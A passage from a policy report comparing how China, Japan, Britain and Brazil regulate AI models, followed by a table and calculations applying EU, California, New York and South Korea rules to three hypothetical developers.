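If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This applies to most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the generative AI filing process by the end of 2024. Companies that only connect to a model already on file can use a simpler local registration.

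The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets numerical tests. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and must refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The risks to check for include discrimination and forbidden political content. Companies that build on someone else's model must choose one already on file, so every public service built on a model depends on its maker's filing.

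According to the Interim Measures, the government takes this approach to give equal weight to development and security. The government also lightened the rules before adopting them. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months to keep it from repeating illegal output. The final text requires effective measures to improve the data and sets no deadline for retraining.

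The trigger is almost the reverse of California's. A start-up with a public chatbot has to pass an assessment before launch, while a laboratory that trains a frontier model only for its own research has no duties under the Interim Measures. This trigger suits a government concerned with what the public reads, but it is a poor way to detect dangerous capabilities early. The measures also would not cover a hiring tool that an employer develops and uses internally, despite their rule against discrimination.

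Penalties come mainly from other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. The authorities can also order a provider to suspend its service, which may hurt a company far more than a fine.

China had no general AI law in late 2026. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025. The government has added narrower rules instead. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has included an article on supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks.

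### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's Parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act has no compute threshold, no licences and no list of high-risk uses. Companies that develop or use AI in their business should try to use it actively and must cooperate with the government's measures, but no one can fine them for failing to do either.

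Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the prime minister heads an AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. A developer that ignores the advice risks embarrassment but faces no penalty under the Act.

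The government argued that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, that many people felt uneasy about the technology, and that existing laws and guidelines could deal with most harms. A job applicant treated unfairly by a hiring tool must therefore rely on employment and data protection law. The approach resembles the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023 but is lighter, because their plan allowed for penalties later. Its success depends on companies answering the government's questions about incidents, and the Act gives officials little leverage over a foreign developer that refuses.

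### Britain: a bill the government has not introduced

Britain has no law on general-purpose models. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. It argued that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation. By February 2024 it accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, but it wanted to understand the risks better first.

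The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, it said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. By late 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier bill, so there is no legal threshold, regulator or penalty to compare.

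Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only when their developers agree. The tests give Britain technical knowledge that many countries with AI laws lack. However, developers can stop cooperating, and the institute cannot order them to fix the problems it finds. A short law requiring access to models would add little work for developers that already provide it.

The employer using the hiring tool must still obey equality and data protection law, so a rejected applicant can bring a claim against the employer. However, the tool's builder has no special right to information from the model's maker.

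### Brazil: two tiers without a compute threshold

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where it was still pending in late 2026, so its duties are not yet binding.

Under the Brazilian Senate's text, every developer of a general-purpose or generative system would have to document it and make a preliminary assessment of its risks. Before commercially releasing a model that posed systemic risk, the developer would also have to test for foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, the environment and the democratic process, document the risks it could not remove, use lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data.

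The Brazilian text sets no compute threshold, like the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, for identifying models that pose systemic risk. Authorities could then consider how widely people use a model and what it can do, but a developer could not know in advance whether the heavier duties applied. The national data protection authority would coordinate enforcement with sector regulators. Fines could reach 2 per cent of a company group's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation.

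The bill would help the builder of the hiring tool more than any of the American frontier laws would. It lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and a developer that offers its model to other companies would have to work with them to reduce risks for as long as it provides the service. The bill's sponsors say this heavier approach is needed to protect fundamental rights and give companies legal certainty. The argument about legal certainty will be stronger once the authorities have explained what counts as systemic risk.

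### Three developers under four laws

Three hypothetical companies show how the enacted laws compare. The first is a small laboratory that trained its model with 7 × 10²³ FLOP, publishes it under a free licence, earns nothing from it and runs no chatbot. The second is a mid-sized company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has revenue of €100 million. The third is a frontier developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has revenue above $500 million, and its model meets South Korea's other two conditions. All three models generate text. The two larger companies each offer a chatbot in South Korea but have no office there.

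The table includes duties that have not taken effect or that authorities do not yet enforce with fines. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies from 1 January 2027.

| | Small open-weight laboratory | Mid-sized company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: duties** | Copyright policy and summary of training content | Documentation, information for builders, copyright policy, training summary; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it | The same as the mid-sized company |
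| **EU: incident deadline** | None | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death | The same |
| **EU: maximum fine** | €15 million | €15 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| **California: duties** | None | None | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, whistleblower channel |
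| **California: incident deadline** | None | None | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **California: maximum penalty** | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| **New York: duties** | None | None | Much as in California, plus information on ownership |
| **New York: incident deadline** | None | None | 72 hours |
| **New York: maximum penalty** | None | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
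| **South Korea: duties** | None | Tell users about AI, label output, appoint a representative | The same, plus risk management, incident response and documentation for the ministry |
| **South Korea: incident deadline** | None | None | 24 hours, then reports within 7 and 15 days |
| **South Korea: maximum fine** | None | 30 million won | 30 million won |

The EU imposes duties on many developers, while the American states impose them on very few. Epoch AI's counts indicate the gap, with at least 201 models above the EU's lower line of 10²³ FLOP but only two with estimates above 10²⁶. The EU requires little of a small laboratory that publishes its model freely, though the laboratory faces the same €15 million maximum fine as a much larger company.

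South Korea falls in between because its transparency rules don't depend on compute. A foreign company must appoint a Korean representative if its AI services earned at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year, so the mid-sized company needs one. That threshold is probably easier to reach than the company expects. The duty applies to its chatbot business and doesn't require it to test the model.

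The laws differ most over the mid-sized company. It has the full set of safety duties in the EU and none in California, New York or South Korea, although its model is the same everywhere. A model of this size costs about $100 million to train, if GPT-4 is a guide. The Future Society's cost range would put compliance between these amounts:

0.07% × $100 million = $70,000

1.34% × $100 million = $1.34 million

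A company with €100 million in revenue could afford even the higher figure, which excludes the cost of delays. The maximum fine is more worrying, because it would be 15 per cent of that company's annual revenue, compared with 3 per cent for a company with revenue above €500 million.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt this company from the safety duties and bring the EU into line with the other three laws. It would also remove the only rule in the table that requires the company to test its model for dangerous capabilities. Whether that is acceptable depends on what models of this size can do, and test results would show that better than a comparison of thresholds.

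All four laws require frontier developers to assess severe risks, reduce them, keep a written record and report incidents. One internal programme could meet most of these requirements if it followed the strictest rule on each point, such as South Korea's 24-hour deadline and the EU's duty to evaluate the model. Complying with all four laws should therefore cost much less than four times as much as complying with one.

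The laws differ more in what authorities can do with the information. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, while the EU and South Korea receive documents that the public may never see. The Commission can demand access to a model and order its recall. South Korea's ministry can inspect a company's premises to check its safety measures, a power the Commission has for AI systems but not for models.

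Penalties differ most of all. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, warn that a single AI decision can break several laws at once and lead to cumulative penalties. For a frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is $300 million. One violation of each of the other three laws, with New York's at the higher rate for a repeat, would add at most:

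$1 million + $3 million + $0.02 million = $4.02 million

The EU accounts for about 99 per cent of the combined maximum fines. A frontier developer can therefore reasonably complain that its potential fines are far larger in the EU than in the other three, but it has much less reason to complain that the EU requires a different kind of work.
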